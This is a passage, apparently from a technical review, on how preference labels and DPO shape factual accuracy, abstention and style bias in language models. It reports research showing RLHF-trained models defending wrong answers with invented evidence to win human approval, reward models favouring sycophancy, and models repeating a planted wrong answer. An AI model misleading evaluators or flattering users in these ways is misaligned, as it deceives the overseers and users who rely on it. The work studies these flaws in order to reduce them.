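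The comparison also included ARENA, a reinforcement-learning method whose reward does not account for missing evidence. Its 8-billion-parameter model answered 87.8% of the answerable HotpotQA questions correctly and refused none of the unanswerable ones. Li and colleagues' proof would suggest this result for a reward that covers only answers, although the proof concerns likelihood training.

### Trading answers for abstentions

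A model can raise its abstention score by declining more often, so a useful test must also include questions it should answer. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) builds such a test from the wiki for the video game Minecraft. Models can search the wiki only as it stood on 31 March 2025. The 700 answerable questions rely on those pages, and the 300 unanswerable ones rely on pages created later. One unanswerable question is how much protection copper horse armour gives, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour.

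Thakur and colleagues counted a response as a correct abstention only if it admitted that the information was missing. A thinking version of Qwen3 32B declared that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would give 0 points. The item's absence from the old pages does not show that it doesn't exist, because the game may have changed since March 2025. In training data, a label that rewards any response without a number would also reward this false denial.

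The researchers tested three models that other teams had trained to abstain. All three abstained more often on unanswerable questions, but they also attempted fewer of the answerable ones. The clearest case was a 3-billion-parameter model trained with Trust-Align, a method introduced by Song and colleagues in 2025 that uses DPO to favour well-supported responses. Its rate of correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. On a plot of the two rates, the trained models lay on or near the best trade-off that ordinary models already achieved, so training had changed the balance between the rates without improving on that trade-off.

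Whether such a move is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is. The Trust-Align model left about 395 of the 700 answerable questions unanswered and avoided about 161 bad responses to the 300 unanswerable ones. To simplify, suppose the original model had attempted every answerable question and both models were right whenever they attempted one. The change would then be worthwhile if an error did more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a correct answer did good. Zhao and colleagues found a more extreme version of the problem when they applied Trust-Align to Qwen3-4B, which then refused 96.6% of unanswerable HotpotQA questions but correctly answered only 11.5% of the answerable ones.

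RBA, which neither study tested, kept its supported accuracy while learning to abstain, so the trade-off can be avoided when the test resembles the training contexts. The Minecraft evaluation was a harder test of generalisation because the models had to recognise missing information in a subject and format that their abstention training was not designed for.

Models abstained correctly less often when they could search further. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, a single search raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%. When models could request up to two more searches, the rate fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B first abstained on a question about an unfamiliar creature called a Sulfur Cube, then answered after retrieving a passage about Magma Cubes.

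### Evidence that covers part of the answer

Retrieved documents often contain only part of the evidence needed to answer a question. If the user asks who was mayor when the library reopened, the council report gives the year but not the mayor. Li and colleagues tested RBA on contexts that contained one supporting document but lacked the others needed for the answer, and the model still answered 83.1% of the time. It had apparently learned to detect when all the support was missing, but not when only some of it was.

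Models not specially trained to abstain have a related weakness: they abstain less often when a page gives an answer that is too general than when it gives none. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions about which disease a drug treats, including "Not enough information to tell" as an option. Some pages named only a broader family of diseases. For example, a page might state that lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia when the expected answer was familial hyperlipidemia. Other pages mentioned neither the disease nor its family. Averaged over three models, the pages that mentioned neither raised the abstention rate by 28.5 points over answering with no page, while the pages naming the family raised it by only 14.7.

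The difference was large for two of the models but close to zero for Qwen2.5-7B. In a second experiment, the team took pages that named the exact disease and either replaced the name with that of the disease's family or deleted the sentence. All three models abstained less when given the family name than when the sentence was deleted, by an average of 17.4 points.

Answering more often is sometimes justified, because partial evidence improves the odds of a guess. Compared with the uninformative pages, the family names led to about 6.1 more correct answers and 7.7 more wrong ones per 100 questions. The extra answers are worth making if the penalty for an error is less than about 0.8 times the reward for a correct answer. In a second set of questions, about which species eat or pollinate one another, there were 2.7 more correct answers and 11.6 more wrong ones, so the penalty would have to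 be less than about 0.23 times the reward.

When a page supports only the broader claim, the best response may be to state that claim. If a document dates a library's reopening only to the late 1980s, "in the late 1980s, but I can't find the exact year" tells the user more than an abstention, and the document fully supports it. In a small test without answer options, between 17.5% and 45% of the models' responses to family-only pages named the family. Rayeed and colleagues count these as failures to give the exact answer, but a labeller could reasonably prefer them, especially if they also say what is missing.

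Training on partial evidence can teach a model to abstain when some of the evidence is missing. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model four contexts per question: irrelevant, partial, just sufficient, and sufficient with extra text. They trained it to abstain on the first two and answer on the last two. The trained model abstained on 93.4% of the insufficient contexts, compared with none for a model trained only on answers. Their loss also penalised switching from abstaining to answering at the wrong point, but this made little difference, since a simpler method trained on the same four contexts abstained on 92.5%. Most of the benefit seems to come from labelling partial contexts as cases for abstention.

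Labels for missing evidence do not teach a model to detect evidence that is complete but false, such as a forged council report. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) told three small models to abstain if the documents were insufficient. The models answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when one document contained a planted wrong answer, and 63% of those answers repeated it.

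A single question can also need both an answer and an abstention. For *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote 30 test cases in which users asked three things at once and the reference material usually covered only one or two. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to use only the material and point out any gaps reduced these rates to 0% and 6%, without any training. This worked much better than the instruction to abstain in Li and colleagues' tests, but the pilot is small and one person wrote all the cases.

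The remaining errors were mostly in the parts that the models answered. The models tended to drop qualifiers, so "most programmes require a score of 6.5" became "the required score is 6.5". One judge model found such errors in 2% of Claude's covered parts and 8% of Llama's, while a stronger judge reading the same responses found them in 17% and 19%. Mohammadi also had trouble telling a close paraphrase from a strengthened claim when he labelled responses by hand, so preference labels that depend on this distinction are likely to be noisy.

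## How style enters preference labels and what the model learns from it

In the library example, 80% of labellers chose a polished answer with an unsupported date over a plain one with the right year. Real labellers make similar mistakes, and training can turn an occasional mistake into a consistent preference. The problem starts with what people notice when they compare answers, and it can grow when a reward model is trained on their choices and again when a policy learns to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

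### What annotators miss

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by language models. A second group marked the same texts for ten types of error. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the quality rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less.

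Some of the texts were answers to a different prompt from the one shown to annotators. Annotators marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the accuracy of a statement does not depend on the prompt. A poor overall impression seems to have lowered the accuracy ratings too, so asking about accuracy separately does not fully isolate it from that impression.

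In a second experiment, the researchers gave five models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. They carefully checked a subset of the responses themselves and compared their labels with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive responses. They also thought the cautious responses contained more factual errors than responses written without such an instruction. The cautious responses actually contained fewer, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

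Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and ratings of quality. The correlation alone does not show that assertiveness raised the quality ratings, since good answers may simply sound more confident. Llama 2 13B Chat, the only model in the experiment known to have had extensive RLHF, was more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways that could explain the result.

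### Approval without accuracy

A direct test is to train a model on human approval and see whether its accuracy also rises. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this with two 7-billion-parameter models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained both with PPO, then asked people to judge responses from before and after training, allowing three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

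For the question-answering task, the researchers tried both a general reward model, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and a specific one, trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. The model that wrote programs earned its reward when its code passed the two simplest tests for each problem, a check that roughly matched how people checked the code.

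| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong responses that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. With the specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance. They had the evidence, because they could see the whole passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long and they had little time to read it. Giving labellers more time may not be enough, since the people whose judgements were used to train the specific reward model had no time limit.

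After training, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. Invented evidence is a false claim, so the reward failed to penalise some false claims as well as favouring persuasive wording. The models are small and old by current standards, but the weakness that training exploited was in the evaluators and the reward, and a more capable model could exploit it too.

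### Reward models exaggerate the pattern

People's tastes do not fully explain how reward models behave. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and vagueness. Long answers often contain more information, so a correlation between length and reward does not show which of the two the model is rewarding, length or information. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite a response to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

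For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, compared with about 50% for random choice. Disagreement exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness but was about 15% for lists. Language models acting as judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

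The training data partly explains the reward models' choices. When only one response in a pair used a list, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%, a slight preference that became a strong one in the reward models. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen, averaged over the five features, was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

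These pairs do not isolate a single feature as well as intended. In the paper's example of added length, the longer answer also makes new claims about exercising for 30 minutes a day and about the hormone cortisol. The human majority's choices are also judgments of taste, so the 39.4% conflict rate does not measure how often the reward models preferred false answers.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) makes the connection to accuracy clearer by using questions with known answers. It tested five reward models, including the leader of a prominent benchmark. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer by an average of 22.6%. The models also scored wrong answers higher without this phrase than with it. A policy trained on such rewards would learn to stop hedging whether or not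 it was right.

Reward models also remained sycophantic. On questions they could otherwise answer, they favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. Sycophancy can also arise without preference labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding that supervised fine-tuning on warmer-sounding conversations, with no preference training, made five models affirm users' incorrect beliefs roughly 40% more often.

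A bias can also reverse. In Fein and colleagues' tests, an older reward model favoured long solutions to school mathematics problems. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, penalised long correct solutions so much that they sometimes preferred short wrong ones. The team reduced the length and hedging biases by finding the direction in a reward model's activations that corresponded to each bias and subtracting it. This did not work for sycophancy, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

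### Why style gets a weight of its own

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how DPO learns these habits. It describes each response by *causal* features, which determine how good the response is, and *spurious* features, which go with the preferred response in the training data but do not make it better. The examples here use one causal feature, factual support ($c$), and one spurious feature, style ($s$).

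Let $\Delta\phi = (\Delta_c, \Delta_s)$ be the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's. The policy is *log-linear*, meaning that the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant for each prompt. If $\theta$ is the change in the weights since the reference policy, the DPO loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\,\theta^\top\Delta\phi)$. The average gradient is

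$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(1-\sigma(\beta\,\theta^\top\Delta\phi)\big)\,\Delta\phi\big]$$

For small $z$, $1-\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{z}{4}$. Substituting this gives

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\theta, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \quad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$$

Training stops when the gradient is zero, which happens at

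$$\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

The vector $\mu$ is the average difference between the two responses on each feature, preferred minus rejected. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the responses differ on each feature and how those differences correlate across features.

### A hundred pairs

Suppose labellers have compared 100 pairs of answers about towns like the one with the library. In each pair, one answer is better in style by one unit. The two answers either have equal support or differ in support by one unit.

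| Preferred answer's support | Its style is better | Its style is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 45 | 15 |
| Worse | 10 | 10 |
| Equal | 15 | 5 |

The preferred answer has better support in 60 pairs and worse support in 20, an average lead of 0.4. It has better style in 70 pairs and worse style in 30, which is also an average lead of 0.4. Support differs in 80 pairs and style in all 100, so the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are 0.8 and 1. The same answer is ahead on both features in 55 pairs, and the features point in opposite directions in 25, so the off-diagonal entry is 0.3. In units of $2/\beta$, the weights are

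$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.3\\ 0.3 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\ 0.4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.394\\ 0.282\end{pmatrix}$$

Support has a larger weight than style, but a large enough difference in style can still outweigh it. If the supported answer is two style units worse than an unsupported one, its score relative to that answer is 0.394 − 2 × 0.282 = −0.169. The trained model therefore ranks the plain "It reopened in 1987" below a sufficiently polished answer that gives 1985, even though labellers chose the better-supported answer three times as often as the worse-supported one.

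Moya and colleagues identify two channels through which style gets its weight. With one feature of each kind, and still in units of $2/\beta$, the weight is

$$\theta_s = \frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

The first term in the numerator is *mean bias*, which reflects that preferred answers are more stylish on average than rejected ones. The second is *correlation leakage*, which reflects that style and support are correlated, so some of the effect of one can be attributed to the other. Here mean bias contributes 0.451 and leakage contributes −0.169. The name "leakage" is slightly misleading in this case because the correlation lowers the weight on style. Well-supported answers tend to be stylish, so support already explains some of their wins.

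Style would get no weight if its average lead were 0.15 instead of 0.4, because the two terms would cancel. They would also cancel if labellers responded only to support, in the way that Bradley-Terry describes, however closely style and support went together. The paper's theorem is that either channel alone generally gives style some weight, which allows for such exceptions. The second exception matters because the paper assumes that changing only the spurious features would not change people's preferences. In the example, labellers do respond to style, since they chose the more stylish answer in 15 of the 20 pairs with equal support.

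Style can also get a weight when labellers ignore it, if the model has no support feature. The best weight on style is then style's average lead divided by $\Sigma_{ss}$, which is 0.4 for these labels and 0.15 for labellers who judged on support alone. So even if every labeller had read the council report, a model without access to it would learn to use style as a substitute.

### Why more of the same data does not help

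Ten million pairs in the same proportions as these 100 would have the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, and so give the same weights. Moya and colleagues use this to divide the error of a deployed model into two parts. Let $J_Q(\theta)$ be the average of $\log\sigma(\beta\,\theta^\top\Delta\phi)$ on the pairs met in deployment, $\theta_Q$ the best weights for those pairs, $\theta_{\text{train}}$ the best weights for the training distribution, and $\hat\theta$ the weights learned from a finite sample. The shortfall is

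$$\underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}})}_{\text{shift error}} + \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}}) - J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

More training data from the same source shrinks the estimation error towards zero but does not change the shift error. The paper calls the shift error irreducible, but different data can reduce it. The shift error does no harm while style predicts quality as it did in training. In the example, the preferred answer's average lead in score is 0.270. If style reversed, so that the better answer was on average 0.4 units worse in style, the lead would fall to 0.045.

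*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports similar evidence from simulated robot tasks. Ordinary preference learning improved only slightly as the number of comparisons rose from 200 to 2,000, which the paper attributes to spurious features. A method that also used people's stated reasons kept improving.

Evidence from much larger models seems to conflict with this. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, using votes as labels. As models and datasets grew, the reward models' choices became less correlated with length and formatting. Early in training, they predicted the winner correctly 82% of the time when it was the longer answer and 57% when it was the shorter. Accuracy then stayed about the same for longer winners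 and rose steadily for shorter ones.

The two results are compatible. In the linear account, the first training step is proportional to $\mu$, so style and support start with equal weights in the 100-pair example, and support gets the larger weight only later in training. A larger model may also detect support that a smaller one misses, which would move the weight on style from 0.4 towards 0.282. Scale can therefore remove excess reliance on style, but not the reliance that comes from the labels themselves. Wang and colleagues found that the models' correlation with style stayed above that of the human votes.

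Some of that remaining gap may come from how they measured it. With the weights above, a model would choose the more stylish answer in 75 of the 100 pairs, while labellers chose it in 70. The model fits the labels well, but the counts differ because it always picks the answer labellers are more likely to choose, while labellers sometimes pick the other one. This cannot explain the results from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, where people and models tended to have opposite preferences.

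The effect of style also depends on the source of the labels. When Wang and colleagues tested their models on other datasets and adjusted for style, the results changed considerably for labels from Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4, but barely changed for labels from trained annotators with strict quality control.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding *ties*, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in their spurious features. A developer could have the sentence about 1987 rewritten in a grander style with the same claims, then label one version the winner at random. Ordinary DPO then trains the policy on these pairs alongside the real ones. Because the labels are random, the loss on a tie is lowest when the policy favours neither response, so ties push the policy to ignore the features that differ between the two.

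If a fraction $\alpha$ of the training pairs are real and the rest are ties, the solution becomes

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = \frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\,\big(\alpha\,\Sigma + (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_{\text{tie}}\big)^{-1}\mu$$

The ties have an average difference of zero on every feature, so they add nothing to $\mu$. The two responses in each tie have the same support, so $\Sigma_{\text{tie}}$ has only a style entry. Adding 100 ties with balanced labels to the 100 pairs makes $\alpha$ one half and gives these results, again in units of $2/\beta$.

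| | 100 pairs | With 100 ties |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on support | 0.394 | 0.450 |
| Weight on style | 0.282 | 0.132 |
| Supported answer, two style units worse | −0.169 | +0.185 |
| Preferred answer's average lead | 0.270 | 0.233 |
| Average lead if style reverses | 0.045 | 0.127 |

The trained model's implied probability of preferring the supported answer rises from 42% to 59%, despite that answer's plainer style. The model's margin shrinks slightly on familiar pairs but grows by more on pairs where style is misleading. The weight on support rises because some preferences for supported answers are no longer attributed to style.

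The formula assumes that the scaled margins $\beta\,\theta^\top\Delta\phi$ are much smaller than 1, but an answer ahead on both features has a margin of 1.35. Solving the full DPO loss numerically gives weights of about 0.47 and 0.34 without ties, and 0.50 and 0.14 with them. The approximation understates most of the weights, but under both methods the supported answer loses without ties and wins with them.

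### How well ties work

In simulations with five causal and five spurious features, Moya and colleagues found that the learned weights matched the formula when margins were small. As predicted, error on shifted data stopped falling even as the training set grew. They then scrambled the features with a nonlinear function and trained a small neural network on them. When the spurious features pointed to the wrong answer, the network's accuracy was about 25%, and adding ties raised it to about 70%.

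Their language-model experiment used invented hotels. They defined a hotel's quality by only its price, distance and rating. Other features, such as building age, chain tier and lobby size, correlated with quality in the training data but did not affect it.

| Training | Spurious features as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
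| DPO with ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The gains are large, and performance on familiar pairs does not fall. Oddly, the model trained with ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent. A model that merely relied less on the spurious features should find the reversed test harder. The two test sets may differ in difficulty. The paper set $\alpha$ to 0.3, which by its definition means that ties made up 70% of the training data. The researchers also knew which features were spurious because they had invented them. They acknowledge that the method still needs testing on natural preference data, where causal and spurious features are entangled.

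A developer may be able to use fewer ties by choosing them well. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* that a tie on which the policy has margin $m$ pushes on the weights with a strength proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$. A tie with a margin of 4 pushes about twice as hard as one with a margin of 1, and a tie with a margin of zero has no effect. Ranking ties by the size of their margin requires only running the model on them. Under a simplifying assumption about how the ties are distributed, this is the best ranking that uses margins alone. In the team's tests, including some on language models, selected ties reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones. A tie with a large margin can still push the weights in an unhelpful direction.

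Bharadwaj and colleagues instead rewrote rejected responses to add an unwanted feature, then trained the reward model to prefer the original winner over the rewritten loser. This trains the model to penalise the feature, whereas ties train it to ignore the feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on jargon and vagueness. But disagreement on lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the reward models had favoured lists about as much as people did before this training and favoured them less afterwards. Similarly, in the 100-pair example, adding 67 pairs in which a supported answer beats a more stylish unsupported one brings the weight on style to about zero, and adding more makes it negative. Ties with balanced labels would only shrink the weight towards zero.

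Other methods adjust for the circumstances in which people gave their labels. In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out that a shared cause, such as the topic or the user's aim, can influence the prompt, the responses and the label. Their loss averages over the possible values of that cause, such as the 18 Reddit communities behind one dataset. The derivation assumes that the dataset records every such cause, so the method cannot adjust for whether a labeller checked the council report if the dataset does not record that.

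### When style has value

Some style preferences may be reasonable rather than spurious, because clear writing helps people. A numbered list is easier to follow when someone is repairing a boiler, and a beginner may need a longer explanation. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that people preferred lists even when the researchers had tried to keep the content the same. Style can also be evidence of accuracy. When Hosking and colleagues carefully labelled responses themselves, they found fewer factual errors in those written in more complex language.

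Removing the influence of style can therefore remove something useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected responses made a reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias tends to shift training pressure to other features correlated with it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) adjusts preference data for many surface features, and acknowledges that this changes what it measures and discards quality differences correlated with those features.

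Developers have to judge which features have value, because the mathematics of ties doesn't determine this. A tie has to contain two equally good responses. If readers understand one version better, the pair is not a tie, and labelling it at random teaches the model that clarity doesn't matter. Even the hotel experiment relied on the assumption that chain tier and renovation year made no difference, though many guests would disagree. Developers can keep ordinary labels for clarity and use ties for features they are confident have no value, such as flattery. Assertiveness is harder to classify, because a confident tone is helpful when the evidence is strong and misleading when it is weak.

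For factual accuracy, it may be more useful to ask how much style should make up for missing support. In the 100-pair example, the ratio of the support weight to the style weight is 1.4, so an advantage of more than 1.4 style units outweighs one unit of support. That threshold is 3.4 units with 100 ties and about 7.4 with 300. A developer might accept a low ratio for restaurant suggestions but would want a very high one for drug doses, because good writing can't compensate for a wrong dose.

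## Label designs that separate factual support from style

Training on ties makes a model less sensitive to style, but ties contain no information about which answers the evidence supports. That information has to come from the labels. A developer can have labellers check each claim against a fixed set of documents and record the result separately from their opinion of the writing. The developer can also choose pairs in which support and style vary independently.

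### From a response to a set of labels

The developer first chooses the evidence and its date. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) used a copy of Wikipedia from 20 December 2021, divided into 33 million passages. That copy cannot support even a true claim about an event in 2022.

The next step is to split each response into claims. The polished library answer contains at least five: the library was restored, the work was painstaking, people love the library, it reopened in spring, and the year it reopened was 1985. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "it reopened in 1987" becomes "the town library reopened in 1987 after the flood". Huang and Chen used GPT-3.5 Turbo to split the responses, rewrite the claims, write up to two search queries for each claim, and judge each claim against the passages the search returned.

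The labeller then marks each claim as supported, contradicted or not found. If the council report gives only the year of reopening, 1987, the labeller marks "1985" as contradicted and the other four claims as not found.

Helpfulness and style go in separate fields, but experiments by Hosking and colleagues suggest that a rater's overall impression of a response can still affect their accuracy ratings. A developer can reduce this effect by giving one person only the list of claims and the evidence, and asking someone else to rate the full response. The list uses the same wording whatever the style of the response, so a curt sentence and an ornate one would both appear as "The library reopened in 1985".

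### Why "not found" does not mean "false"

Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true. A search finds support for 60 of the true claims and evidence against 10 of the 20 false ones. The other 30 claims, 20 of them true, are marked "not found". A developer who treated all 30 as false would penalise two true claims for every false one. Most of those true claims would probably concern subjects the documents cover poorly, so the model might learn to avoid obscure topics instead of errors.

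Treating "not found" as acceptable has the opposite problem, because it lets a model add details that no one can check, such as "painstaking". A better approach is to search again. If the claim is still not found, one option is to prefer a version that omits it or admits the gap, as in the evidence-removed examples that teach abstention. The other is to drop the pair from the comparison of support. For example, if one answer gives 1984, the other gives 1985 and the search finds neither year, the pair does not show which answer is better supported.

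### Pairs that vary one thing at a time

Labels on claims can't separate support from style if the two always go together. In the linear model used earlier, the score gap between two responses is $\theta_c\Delta_c + \theta_s\Delta_s$, where $c$ stands for support and $s$ for style. If the preferred response leads by one unit on both in every pair, every gap equals $\theta_c + \theta_s$. A model that puts all its weight on support then has the same loss as one that puts the same weight on style, however many pairs the developer collects.

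Two kinds of pair solve this problem. In the first, the responses differ in support but match in style, as with "It reopened in 1987" and "It reopened in 1985". The style difference $\Delta_s$ is zero, so the label affects only the weight on support. In the second, the responses have the same support but differ in style, as with "It reopened in 1987" and "The library opened its doors once more in 1987", so the label affects only the weight on style.

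Suppose labellers choose the supported answer in 45 of 50 pairs that differ in support, and the grander answer in 35 of 50 pairs that differ in style. In each case, the DPO loss is lowest when the scaled weight equals the log-odds of the choices:

$$\beta\theta_c = \ln\tfrac{45}{5} \approx 2.20, \qquad \beta\theta_s = \ln\tfrac{35}{15} \approx 0.85$$

One unit of support is therefore worth about 2.6 units of style. If the developer decides that grandeur has no value, they can label the style pairs as ties, which reduces $\theta_s$ to zero without changing $\theta_c$.

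Real responses rarely come in pairs that match in style but differ in accuracy, so such pairs have to be written. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three subtle errors while staying fluent and confident. Because all the rewritten answers are the rejected ones, a model trained on these pairs can learn to recognise traces of the rewriting instead of the errors. If the language model that adds the errors also paraphrased the correct answers, both answers in each pair would have similar traces.

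### How the scoring rule picks the winner

Designers still have to turn the claim labels into a preference between responses. Suppose response A makes 8 claims, 7 of them supported, and response B makes 4, all supported. *Precision*, the share of claims that are supported, is 0.875 for A and 1 for B, so ranking by precision puts B first. But a model can achieve perfect precision by making only one safe claim.

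*Recall* corrects for this by comparing the number of supported claims with a target $K$, up to a maximum of 1. With a target of 8, recall is 0.875 for A and 0.5 for B. F1 combines the two measures:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2s}{n + K} \quad \text{if } s \le K$$

Here $s$ is the number of supported claims and $n$ is the total number of claims. A scores 0.875 and B scores 0.667, so A ranks higher on F1.

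The rule also determines when a model gains by adding a claim it is unsure of. The last column of the table shows the probability of support a fifth claim needs to raise B's expected score.

| Scoring rule | A | B | Preferred | B should add a claim if its chance of support is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.875 | 1 | B | Never worth adding |
| F1, target of 4 | 0.933 | 1 | B | Never worth adding |
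| F1, target of 8 | 0.875 | 0.667 | A | Above 33% |
| Supported claims minus 3 × unsupported | 4 | 4 | Neither | Above 75% |
| Supported claims minus 5 × unsupported | 2 | 4 | B | Above 83% |

With a target of 8, F1 rewards B for adding a claim more likely unsupported than supported. That may be acceptable for film recommendations but not for drug interactions. The last two rules use an explicit error penalty like the one for abstention, and a developer can penalise contradicted claims more than those not found.

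The recall formula printed in *FACTALIGN* counts all claims towards the target, even unsupported ones. Under that formula, B could raise its F1 from 0.667 to 0.702 by adding an unsupported claim. The reported scores fit a formula that counts only supported claims, so the printed one is probably a misprint.

### Labels for responses and sentences

Early designs used claim scores only to rank whole responses. In 2023, Tian and colleagues built preference pairs using FActScore, which measures how many of a response's claims a reference source supports, and improved the accuracy of the biographies that models wrote. This kind of ranking shows which response is better supported overall, but not which claims account for the difference.

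Huang and Chen added a label for each sentence. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which is related to DPO but needs only a good-or-bad label for each response instead of a preference pair. Without constant weights, the loss is $1-\sigma(\beta(\ell - z_0))$ for a good response and $1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - \ell))$ for a bad one, where $\ell$ is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $z_0$ is the policy's average divergence from the reference. A response counted as good if its F1, with a target of 100 claims, was above 0.75. The sentence-level loss has the same form but treats each sentence as a reply to the prompt and the sentences before it. A sentence counted as good only if all its claims had support.

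Suppose a response correctly gives the years when a library closed and reopened, then invents a mayor who cut the ribbon. Sentence-level labels can penalise the invention without penalising the correct dates. They are still coarse, because a sentence with four supported claims and one invented adjective is labelled bad.

The results for Gemma-2B after one round of training show what each label contributed.

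| Training | F1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 61.7 | 77.4 |
| General preference data | 68.9 | 69.9 |
| General data and response labels | 73.1 | 73.3 |
| General data, response labels and sentence labels | 77.1 | 78.4 |

General preference data raised F1 but lowered precision by more than 7 points, which suggests the model wrote more claims and got a larger share of them wrong. Only the version with sentence labels recovered the lost precision.

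After three rounds, each with newly sampled responses, F1 reached 86.5 and precision 79.6. The average number of claims per response also doubled, from 66.8 to 135.1, so unsupported claims rose from about 15 to 28. The evaluation prompts asked for as much detail as possible, which suits a scoring rule with a target of 100 claims, but a user who wanted a short answer might prefer the original model. The result was better for Llama 3 8B, whose average number of claims rose only from 121.5 to 132.6 while its unsupported claims fell from about 34 to 29.

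### Flipping labels and adding a margin

Chaduvula and colleagues used a simpler label in their method, F-DPO. Each response gets a value $h$, which is 0 if a judge considers it factual and 1 if not. If labellers preferred a response with $h = 1$ to one with $h = 0$, F-DPO swaps the winner and loser. If both responses have the same value, the original preference stands. Style therefore determines the label only when the judge finds no difference in factuality.

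The loss also includes a margin:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m - \lambda(h_l - h_w)\,]\big)$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in ordinary DPO, $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the values for the winner and loser, and $\lambda$ is 100 in the main experiments. If $\beta$ is 0.1, an ordinary DPO pair has almost no weight once $m$ reaches 40. With the margin, a pair that differs in factuality starts with a weight of almost 1 and still has it when $m$ is 40, so the model keeps learning from that pair long after ordinary DPO would have almost stopped.

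The researchers trained on 45,000 pairs of responses: 20,000 with one factual and one non-factual response, 15,000 with two factual responses and 10,000 with two non-factual ones. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

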